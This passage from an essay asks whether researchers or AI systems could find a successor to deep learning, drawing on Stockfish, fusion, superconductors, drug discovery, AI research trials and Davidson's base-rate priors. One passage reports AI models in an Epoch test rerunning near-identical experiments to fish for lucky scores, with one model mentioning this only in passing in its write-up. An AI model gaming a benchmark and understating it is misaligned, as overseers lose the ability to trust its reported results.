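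A change in 2020 came closer to settling it. Stockfish's developers adopted a small network that the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu had designed for shogi, a related game. It runs on an ordinary processor because a move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can update the previous calculation instead of starting again. The developers trained it largely on scores that the old Stockfish had produced after searching ahead, so the network learned to estimate from the position alone what the hand-written formula could determine only with further search. In matches between the two versions, the new one won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. By early 2024 the developers had deleted the hand-written formula.

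The network won on the same kind of machine, so this time compute doesn't explain the result. Many volunteers had spent twelve years improving hand-written rules for evaluating chess positions, with an exact test for every idea, and gradient descent still produced a better evaluation. It is hard to see why hand-written rules would do better at evaluating a conversation or a medical case, where nobody can test a change by playing thousands of games.

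Stockfish, however, still searches possible moves with a refined version of a method from the early decades of AI. Using this search, it has generally beaten programs that use much larger networks and search far fewer positions. Even without its network, it would defeat any human player. It is therefore a real hybrid by the test of removing the trained network, and its central process is arguably outside deep learning.

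## What large searches in other fields show

AI is only one field, so its history is thin evidence about how long searches take. Other fields have also spent decades trying to make something they could name but did not yet know how to make. Lists of such searches tend to contain only famous successes, which makes persistence look more reliable than it is. The cases below were instead chosen because a whole field was seeking a named goal and the effort can be estimated at least roughly. This rule is close to a category Davidson uses in forecasting AGI, which covers technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build.

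| Search | Dates | Rough effort | What ended or prolonged the wait | Measure of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | 1799–1903 | dozens of serious experimenters | lighter engines, a wind tunnel, work on control | lift, length of glides |
| Nuclear reactor | 1933–1942 | a few laboratories, then a wartime programme | a chance finding, then money and purer materials | neutron multiplication |
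| Fusion power | 1951 to now | over $1 billion a year by the early 1980s | wrong theory, poor instruments, uneven funding | temperature × density × time |
| Warmer superconductors | 1911 to now | a small field, then thousands of physicists | two people tried an unfashionable material | record temperature |
| New drugs | 1950 to now | cost per drug doubled every nine years until 2010 | poor tests, competition from cheap old drugs | trials in patients, late and expensive |
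| Famous conjectures | half settled within about 117 years | unknown | new theory, computers, recently AI | none until a proof is complete |

Conjectures don't fully meet the rule, because nobody records the hours mathematicians spend on them, but they are included as the only case with a large sample that contains failures. The rule also excludes some very large failures, such as the alchemists' centuries of attempts to turn lead into gold, because nobody knows how many alchemists there were.

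### Searches with a measure of progress

In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion. No engine of his time was light enough to fly it, so more inventors could have made little progress towards powered flight before petrol engines arrived late in the nineteenth century.

A good engine was not enough, though. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the US War Department and an engine of about 52 horsepower, but his aircraft crashed into the Potomac River twice in late 1903. Nine days after the second crash, Orville and Wilbur Wright flew with a 12-horsepower engine, having spent about $1,000. They had concentrated on control, which Langley had neglected. They had also found a cheap way to test wing designs. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published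 figures, they built a small wind tunnel and tried about 200 model wings in it.

The nuclear reactor took only nine years to go from idea to machine. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear reaction could sustain itself if some element released more than one neutron for each neutron it absorbed. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he wrongly suspected beryllium and found little support for a large project.

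The right element was uranium, which Enrico Fermi split in 1934 without realising it. Fermi expected the products to be close to uranium in the periodic table. The Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes how he took two of them for new, heavier elements and couldn't identify the others. He won a Nobel Prize for that work in 1938. That December, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in a similar experiment, and physicists soon worked out that the uranium had split.

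Progress was then very fast. By March 1939 three teams had found that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Physicists could now work on raising k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A chain reaction requires k to reach 1, and nobody knew whether it could. A test pile of uranium and graphite gave 0.87 in September 1941, and the next gave 0.918. With purer graphite, and uranium metal in place of uranium oxide, the best test arrangement reached 1.07, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official wartime history.

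Money mattered a great deal by this stage. In 1939 Szilard struggled to raise $35,000 for materials. The reactor that Fermi's team started in December 1942 contained about $1 million worth of materials, according to the Nuclear Museum. A similar sum in 1934 might have paid for many experiments on beryllium.

### Fusion, the long wait

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. Fusion researchers have a good measure of how close they are to their goal, the triple product, which multiplies the fuel's temperature by its density and by how long a machine can confine it. They have worked on the problem for 75 years with a lot of funding, but no fusion power plant exists.

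When the US fusion programme began in 1951, the physicist Lyman Spitzer planned to find out within four years whether controlled fusion was possible, and to have effectively a prototype power reactor running within ten. IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024) explains that Spitzer and others had treated the fuel, a very hot gas called a plasma, as a collection of independent particles, but in their machines it churned and escaped. US funding rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958, but the plasma kept escaping.

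The first big advance came from a Soviet design, the tokamak, which other countries had ignored for a decade because it looked too cumbersome for a power station. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported a temperature of 10 million degrees, ten times what Spitzer's latest machine had reached, and confinement up to 20 times as long. Foreign researchers suspected a measurement error, but British scientists took a new laser thermometer to the Soviet Union and confirmed the result in 1969. By 1972 other countries had 17 tokamaks under construction, although nobody really knew why the design worked so well.

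From then on, physicists relied on scaling laws much like those for neural networks. Doubling a tokamak's radius, for example, might quadruple how long it could confine the plasma, so progress required larger and more expensive machines.

In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan blames much of the delay on a lack of funding. Budgets collapsed after energy prices fell in the 1980s, and he says the programme then stagnated for twenty years. He directs a fusion research centre, so he has an interest in this explanation, but it is plausible for that period. It doesn't explain the delay in the 1950s, when US funding grew about 27-fold in five years but the theory was still wrong.

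In 2022, a US government laser facility got more energy out of fusion fuel than its lasers delivered to it, though the lasers used far more energy than the fuel released. CSIS's *Powering U.S. Innovation* puts the facility's cost at about $3.5 billion. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, expects its SPARC tokamak to reach net energy in 2027, according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Funding the fusion revolution*. SPARC can be fairly small because its magnets use a kind of superconductor that nobody knew about when the large tokamaks of the early 1980s were designed.

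### A find in an unfashionable material

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only when it is cold enough. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury, at about 4 kelvin (4 degrees above absolute zero). By 1973 the record temperature had risen to 23 kelvin, an average gain of 0.3 degrees a year, and it stayed there for 13 years. Many physicists took the standard theory to mean that no material would superconduct much above 30 kelvin. Bernd Matthias, who had found hundreds of superconductors, is said to have advised colleagues to stay away from oxides.

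In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at about 35 kelvin in an oxide of copper, barium and lanthanum. They had been testing oxides for about three years as a side project. French chemists had already made the compound for other reasons, but hadn't cooled it enough to notice its superconductivity.

Thousands of physicists joined in. Within months of the first paper, a group in the United States replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached 93 kelvin, warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen. Steven Byrnes expects similarly rapid improvement after the first success of a brain-like method. But the superconductors didn't keep improving that quickly. Researchers reached about 135 kelvin in 1993, and that record for ordinary pressure stood for at least 30 years despite tens of thousands of papers. Physicists still disagree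 about how these materials work.

Theory was a better guide to another family of superconductors. Calculations had suggested that hydrogen-rich compounds would superconduct at high temperatures if squeezed hard enough. In 2015 researchers in Germany observed superconductivity at 203 kelvin in one of them, at more than a million times atmospheric pressure. They needed both the theory and a press that could reach that pressure, and the result has had little practical use so far.

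The physicists who avoided oxides shared one wrong assumption, like the teams in the earlier example. Hiring more of them would probably have produced more metal alloys with transition temperatures near the record of 23 kelvin. Bednorz and Müller made progress by studying oxides instead, and the larger group of researchers became useful once that work showed them where to look.

### More candidates, fewer drugs per dollar

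Drug companies have become much better at producing and testing candidates. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that chemists became perhaps 800 times more productive at making drug-like molecules during the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s.

Yet the cost of research per approved drug, after inflation, doubled about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. That is nearly seven doublings, so a dollar of research in 2010 bought about a hundredth as much as in 1950. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues called this Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. The industry still produced 20 to 30 new drugs in a typical year.

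Scannell, in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, thinks old successes are partly to blame for the decline. When a drug's patent expires, the drug becomes much cheaper but works as well as before, so any new drug for the same disease has to compete with it. Companies therefore move to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where laboratory tests are bad at predicting what will help a patient.

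A simplified version of Scannell and Bosley's model shows why bad tests do so much damage. Let ρ be the correlation between a candidate's test score and how well it really works. If both follow a bell curve, and a company picks the best scorer out of N candidates, then

expected quality of the pick = ρ × m(N)

where m(N) is the highest score one would expect among N candidates, in standard deviations above the average. For 1,000 candidates, m is about 3.24. A test with a correlation of 0.5 therefore picks a drug about 1.6 standard deviations better than average. If the correlation drops to 0.4, the company needs about 23,000 candidates to do equally well. With a correlation of zero, no number of candidates is enough. Scannell and Bosley found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in how many candidates a company can test.

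Anyone looking for a replacement for deep learning has a similar problem. They can afford to test new methods only in small experiments, which imperfectly predict how a method performs at full size, as the history of the transformer showed. A better test could help more than having ten times as many researchers. New methods must also compete with cheap, well-tuned neural networks, much as new drugs compete with old ones. If deep learning stalled, those networks would stop improving but wouldn't get worse.

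Companies have little reason to pay for better tests, because competitors can use the results. Scannell notes that about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, based on laboratory models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. AI may be slightly better off, since nonprofits such as the ARC Prize Foundation pay for public tests of learning.

Drug approvals have roughly doubled since about 2010. Scannell attributes the upturn partly to genetics, which gave researchers better tests for some rare diseases. But the number of drugs in development also rose about fourfold between 2001 and 2025, according to figures in Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) estimates the cost of a new drug at more than $3.5 billion and finds no sustained recovery in efficiency.

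### How long famous conjectures last

A conjecture is a proposed mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for AI Impacts, Bergal analysed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, using a statistical method that accounts for the unsolved ones. The time to a solution fitted a curve with a half-life of 117 years. On that curve, an open conjecture has about a 6% chance of being solved in any given decade, however long it has already been open.

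A constant chance is surprising, because the number of mathematicians has grown enormously. Perhaps more people did speed things up, but the easier conjectures were solved first and the remaining ones were harder, so the two effects cancelled out. The sample could also be misleading, because, as Bergal points out, people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and may find a conjecture more notable because it was hard.

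New theory or new machines often seem to make long-standing problems solvable. Fermat's Last Theorem dates from 1637. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that it would follow from a newer conjecture about certain curves, which gave Andrew Wiles a definite target, and Wiles finished the proof in 1994. The four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map, was proposed in 1852 but not proved until 1976, when two mathematicians used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases.

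These waiting times describe people working without AI. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, 2026). With AI, the half-life of today's open conjectures could be far shorter than 117 years.

### Whether anyone leaves breakthroughs lying about

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* lists wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions as profitable breakthroughs that people overlooked. They are counterexamples to the argument that people rarely overlook such breakthroughs, so somebody would probably have found a better route to general intelligence by now.

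Bernard Sadow applied for a patent on a wheeled suitcase in 1970, and several department stores turned him down. Other inventors had put wheels on suitcases decades earlier, but few customers wanted wheeled bags while porters carried their luggage. Bitcoin, which appeared in 2008, is a better example of an idea that people could have had earlier. Its main ingredients, such as chains of time-stamped records and puzzles that require a lot of computation to solve, existed by the late 1990s. The torpedo bat, which has more wood where a batter usually hits the ball, became famous in 2025. Baseball's rules had long allowed it, though people still argue about how much it helps.

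Hardly anyone was looking for these things, whereas thousands of people are looking for general intelligence. Fields with large, active searches are a fairer comparison, and they too sometimes overlook what they are looking for. Chemists had made magnesium diboride since the 1950s, and laboratories could order it from a supplier. In 2001 Japanese researchers found that it superconducts at 39 kelvin. Any low-temperature laboratory could have discovered this in the 1960s, and the compound would have held the record for the highest superconducting temperature for about two decades.

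Magnesium diboride was also easy to test. A physicist can cool a sample and measure its resistance in a day or so, but a new learning method may need years of tuning before a poor result is good evidence against it. If physicists missed a superconductor they could buy from a catalogue, AI researchers could also have missed a good method that looked bad when they first tried it.

Nuclear chain reactions are harder to classify. The obvious objection is that they couldn't have come much earlier because physicists first had to understand the nucleus. Byrnes replies that a new kind of AI could also be waiting for some missing piece of understanding. His reply is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that the breakthrough is already there to be found. Fermi's experiment fits that claim better, since physicists had the evidence of fission for more than four years without recognising it.

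The known examples are also an undercount, because people usually learn that a discovery was within reach only after someone makes it. Their rarity is therefore weaker evidence against a hidden method than it seems, but the undercount is no reason to think such a method exists.

### Which searches look most like this one

The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, as birds did for flight. Researchers therefore know that they are not, like the alchemists, pursuing something their methods could never produce. But how much this helps depends on whether anyone can copy the mechanism. Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards kept their balance by twisting their wingtips, and he used the idea in his gliders. Other inventors copied the flapping without success. The sun shows that fusion works, but it confines its fuel with gravity, which no laboratory can do. The brain's mechanism looks easier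 to copy than the sun's, because it works at an ordinary temperature on about 20 watts.

Flight is also a poor match because the Wrights could measure lift. Fermi's team could likewise watch k rise from 0.87, but researchers have no agreed measure of how close a rival to deep learning is to general intelligence. AlexNot's 13% on ARC-AGI-2 might mean that program search is well on its way to general intelligence, or that it has nearly reached its limit. Mathematicians also can't measure how close they are to proving a conjecture, though they can at least check a finished proof.

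Superconductivity research before 1986 is probably the closest match to a stalled deep learning field. Progress had stopped, most researchers were looking in the same kinds of material, and they could not tell from the records of known superconductors where to find better ones. The main difference is the cost of a test. In that respect, the search for another method looks more like drug discovery, where only the expensive tests are reliable.

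In physics, large numbers of researchers made the most progress after a small group had found something that worked. Tokamaks spread across the world within about four years of the Soviet announcement, and the highest temperature at which copper oxides were known to superconduct rose from 35 to 93 kelvin in about a year. A stall in deep learning would free thousands of researchers before anyone had made an equivalent discovery. They would be most useful then if many of them tested ideas that their colleagues considered unpromising, but employers and funders rarely pay people to do that.

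## Whether AI systems can do the searching

Few people want to spend a career on ideas their colleagues consider unpromising. AI systems don't have careers to risk, so if they could do the work of good researchers, a company could run thousands of copies and assign as many as it liked to neglected methods.

AI systems could increase research effort far faster than hiring could. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts growth in the effective number of human researchers at no more than about 4% a year, and growth in AI research effort at 25-fold or more a year. Better-trained models account for a factor of ten, and extra compute to run them for a factor of 2.5. Much of this growth depends on new chips. If compute stayed fixed, better algorithms alone would still increase research effort about threefold a year, or more than 200-fold over five years. Transformer's *When AI starts writing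 itself* reports Tom Davidson's guess that fewer than a hundred top researchers drive the field's biggest innovations. Adding a thousand equally good AI copies would increase that number more than tenfold.

Success of this kind would make the original question harder to answer. A symbolic reasoner designed by language models would still count as another method, but language models are built with deep learning, so it would be odd to say that research had succeeded *without* it. Steven Byrnes doubts that this will happen, and writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that he isn't sure he would care if it did, because he considers the world before the new paradigm less of a problem than the world after it.

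An AI system that could do everything a first-rate scientist does would already be close to AGI, and nobody would need another method. If deep learning stalled, its systems would have to be good enough at research to find a successor while remaining well short of people at something else important. That is quite possible, since current models are much better at mathematics and programming than at learning from experience on the job.

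### The feedback loop

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors model how AI could speed up AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Compute runs AI systems, which add to the effort of human researchers. That effort produces better algorithms, and better algorithms make the next AI systems more capable. Progress keeps accelerating, with no extra people or chips, if

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

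Cunningham and his co-authors set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop can therefore sustain itself if each extra point makes research about 15% more productive.

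How much each point adds to research effort is the least certain part of the argument, because almost nobody has measured it. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since coding agents appeared. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, though Cunningham and his co-authors think the survey answers were probably too high. At 9%, doubling research effort would yield 4.5 points, which would raise effort by only about half, so each round of improvement would be smaller than the one before.

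The figure has probably risen since. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR studied Anthropic and estimated that the company had recently accelerated about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how long the acceleration might last.

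Even if AI systems keep accelerating AI research, that research could stay within deep learning. Cunningham and his co-authors expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, and less where they take many, such as designing new kinds of network. Suppose two parts of a process each use half the compute. If AI cut the compute for one part by a factor of a thousand but couldn't improve the other, the total would fall by only about half, so a burst of progress could end because of the part AI couldn't improve. Cunningham and his co-authors do allow that a system built to optimise benchmarks might find something more fundamental, such as an algorithm that learns from little data and keeps updating its weights in use.

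### Tasks that only people can do

Under the standard formula for research effort, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The formula implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same reasoning, enough copies of a mediocre AI system could replace an excellent one.

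Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks, of which AI can do a share α. However cheap AI labour becomes, research output can't exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers. The elasticity σ here measures how far plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another, and at 0 no task can make up for any other. For that value and Tadepalli's usual 0.61, the limits, as multiples of what the people could do alone, are:

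| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if σ = 0.61 | Limit if σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6× | 2× |
| 90% | 370× | 10× |
| 99% | 134,000× | 100× |

I suspect the search for a new paradigm is closer to the right-hand column. If AI systems can run experiments but can't tell which strange idea deserves years of work, running many more experiments would do little to make up for that.

A stall would make these limits much more important, because α would stop rising. Researchers could still run more copies as models got cheaper, but the extra copies would help only until research reached the limit for the share of tasks AI could do when the stall began. If that share were 50%, researchers would have a useful assistant, and at 99% they might have more help than they could direct.

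Tadepalli estimates how fast α rises from METR's timings of skilled people on 96 tasks. Each time the length of task that AI can handle doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The estimate measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes. That seems reasonable for programming, but a new paradigm may be hard to find for reasons that have little to do with the hours of work involved.

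When Tadepalli ran the model with many plausible inputs, AI progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The model also treats AI with better judgment than any human researcher as only a gain in efficiency.

### Tests of AI researchers

AI systems already do much of the routine research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, which implies that agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive.

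METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial in which people tried to speed up a training script. Those using Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those using Opus 4.6, an older model, got in eight. Such gains free people to think about harder problems, but this task had a definite target, and progress could be measured with a clock.

Inventing a method is more demanding. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to devise a new way of training a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their methods with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

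GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch adjusted for that. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Anyone using thousands of such models as researchers would have to check their work carefully.

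Newer models did better, largely because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a partial copy of SDPO, but scored lower than the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results, even though the method was already known to work. A model that does this would be badly suited to developing a method that nobody has made work yet.

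*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects. The researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credits for chips, and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

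The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and neither changed direction much afterwards. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent only $1,130 and $1,235. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

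Two projects are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Still, neither paper was borderline. The way the agents failed is also worrying for a search outside deep learning, because a promising new method may do badly in its first small tests.

Anthropic has more encouraging evidence about judgment. Cunningham and his co-authors cite a comparison in which the company's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at AI research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. Even so, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's view that Claude can handle the incremental work *between* major paradigm shifts. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*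 (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI researchers said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra were still mostly human, though one specialist credited an agent with suggesting important ideas.

Human entrants in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible have contributed new methods such as Muon, a way of adjusting a network's weights that cut training time by 21% (Cunningham and Shetty, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, 2026). Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave AI agents a version of the task without internet access so that they couldn't copy other entries. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

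### What a proof checker provides

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can help find something people had sought for more than a century. Levent Alpöge guided the approach, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November. The original proof had 17 million lines, and a version with 76,000 lines appeared five days later. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, used a computer to confirm both versions and described his checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

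That same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to one of the biggest open problems in optimisation. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, 2026) explains that the solution is an efficient algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. AI systems can therefore discover important algorithms that don't involve neural networks.

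These successes are evidence against the view that AI can only rearrange what people already know. They also show that a search can succeed without a good measure of how close it is to its goal, since nobody could have said in October how far away a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was. But mathematicians had a different advantage, because a computer could check their work. Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Lean can also check an intermediate result as soon as it is written, and a correct result stays correct even if the rest of the attempt fails. An AI system can make thousands of attempts and keep the parts that pass.

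No program can check whether a new learning method will lead to general intelligence. Researchers have to build it, train it and see what it can do, and results from a small version may be misleading. Suppose AI systems propose 10,000 methods, one of which would work at full size, and a small experiment wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones. About 500 bad methods would pass and need full-sized tests. At $200,000 each, roughly what a human lifetime's worth of compute cost in 2025, the tests would cost $100 million. If each test took as much compute as training GPT-4, they would cost nearly $7 billion.

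A large AI company could afford the first cost and perhaps the second. It would be worse if the one good method failed in the small experiment, because running more AI researchers wouldn't help unless some of them kept working on that method anyway.

Work that no program can check also takes up experts' time. A thousand projects like those of Kirgis and colleagues would cost $1.2 million, at about $1,200 each, not counting chips. If an expert took two days to review each paper, the reviews would take 2,000 working days. AI reviewers could do some of this work. In the Kirgis study, they noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

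The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent months tuning a small language model by hand, then let an agent work on it for one night, and it found improvements he had missed. He thinks people should leave the work to AI where results are easy to measure, but he expects AI to do worse where they aren't, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*.

### Whether AI researchers would leave deep learning

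AI systems that do research would probably stay close to deep learning if people didn't direct them. They learned about AI from a literature dominated by deep learning, and most of the code they can build on was written for it. Their owners also have products to improve and data centres full of chips that suit large networks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that its agents still rarely do high-level planning. People therefore still choose the research direction for most of these systems.

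ASI-ARCH, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had more freedom than most because it came up with its own hypotheses about network design. It tested them in 1,773 experiments, using 20,000 hours of chip time. AI Central's *Self-Improvement* reports that it discovered 105 designs with leading results. All 105 use linear attention, a variant of the attention mechanism in transformers that needs less computation, so the search produced variations on one kind of deep network.

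A thousand copies of one model are also an extreme case of teams that share an assumption. If the model wrongly predicts that an approach will fail, all the copies may ignore it. Their owner could give each group a different assumption, which would be far easier than persuading human researchers to change fields. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did not follow explicit instructions about how long to explore, and an agent told to spend a year on program search might similarly return to a more familiar approach.

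Case and Danger built AlexNot, a symbolic puzzle solver, with Claude's help. It is a small example of AI working outside deep learning at people's request. A more ambitious attempt could begin by modifying Epoch's test to forbid gradient descent, give agents a few thousand hours of computing, and compare their results with a recent human advance in program search or evolutionary methods. If the agents matched that advance, it would be a much better reason to expect that they could continue the search after a stall.

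## Turning the record into a probability

Forecasters who distrust detailed arguments about a technology often start from a base rate, which is how often similar efforts have succeeded. In 2021 Davidson worked out base rates for AGI in unusual detail. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI became a field, and learned only three things each year: how many people were working on AI, how much compute they used, and whether anyone had built AGI. He then asked how likely this person should think AGI was in the years ahead.

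### Laplace's rule and its repair

In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for events we know almost nothing about. Applied to AI, it treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at first that every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). By 2020 AI researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, so by this rule the chance for the following year was 1/66, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 20%.

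Davidson thought this far too high, because the rule gives a probability of 1/2 before any failures. The founders of AI would have had to expect a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones.

His more general rule has two adjustable numbers:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(N + n/v)

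The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success one would have given the first year of research before anyone had tried. The number of "virtual successes", v, sets how quickly failures lower that estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of work then fail. The annual chance falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/600 with a tenth of one, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson found the drop to 1/600 too large and the drop to 1/105 too small, and he mostly used one virtual success.

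With v = 1, the chance of failing in all of the next m trials is

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … = (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1)

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. Davidson's preferred first-trial probability was 1/300. For the 16 years from 2020 to 2036, the chance of AGI is therefore 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

The 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. They are therefore a weak reason to think AGI is very unlikely soon, unless someone was already very pessimistic in 1956.

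The starting date matters little for the same reason. Starting the count in 2000, when a rich organisation could first afford a computer about as powerful as the brain, raises the 4.2% to 4.8%. The count could also start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then. Counting every year equally would then give 0.2%, but technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weighted the years by technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and the result was 3.1%.

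### Where 1 in 300 comes from

The first-trial probability does most of the work, and it is also the hardest number to justify. Davidson compared AGI with four groups of past or present efforts:

| Comparison | First-trial probability it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 |
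| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

He considered the first group the most relevant. His 11 examples had taken a median of 75 years, but he had picked them from successful fields, and his cautious estimate allows for that. The second group works as a check, because if researchers are pursuing ten transformative technologies and the method gives each a high chance of arriving soon, it predicts more revolutions than anyone should expect. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least.

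Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak, and he accepted anything from 1/1000 to 1/100. That range gives a probability of between 1.5% and 9% by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a plain guide to the method, also warns that the choice of comparisons greatly affects the conclusions.

A second calculation shows how much the rate depends on which efforts are counted. The 2021 mapping project that divided the routes to human-level machines into seven gave a rough example based on nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer. Those three efforts took about 88 years of work combined, and only the first two have succeeded. Two successes in 88 years is a rate of 1 in 44 a year, nearly seven times Davidson's. If the list had included more failures, the rate could just as easily have been lower than his.

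### Counting researchers instead of years

A calendar year counts as one trial whether ten people are working or ten thousand, so this definition can't measure the effect of adding researchers. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI.

His reason for using a percentage comes from the economists' formula for research effort. If ideas get harder to find and duplication is ignored, the level of technology A depends on total research to date, R, as

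A = k × R^(1/β)

where k is a constant and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. A 1% rise in R always raises A by the same percentage. If every such step in technology is equally likely to be the one that produces AGI, then so is every 1% rise in R. The value of β doesn't matter, because it changes only the size of the steps.

Davidson rejected the simpler idea of counting each researcher-year as a trial. In a growing field, that method concentrates the probability in a few particular decades, and the estimated chance of success in the next year would be just as high after a thousand years of failure.

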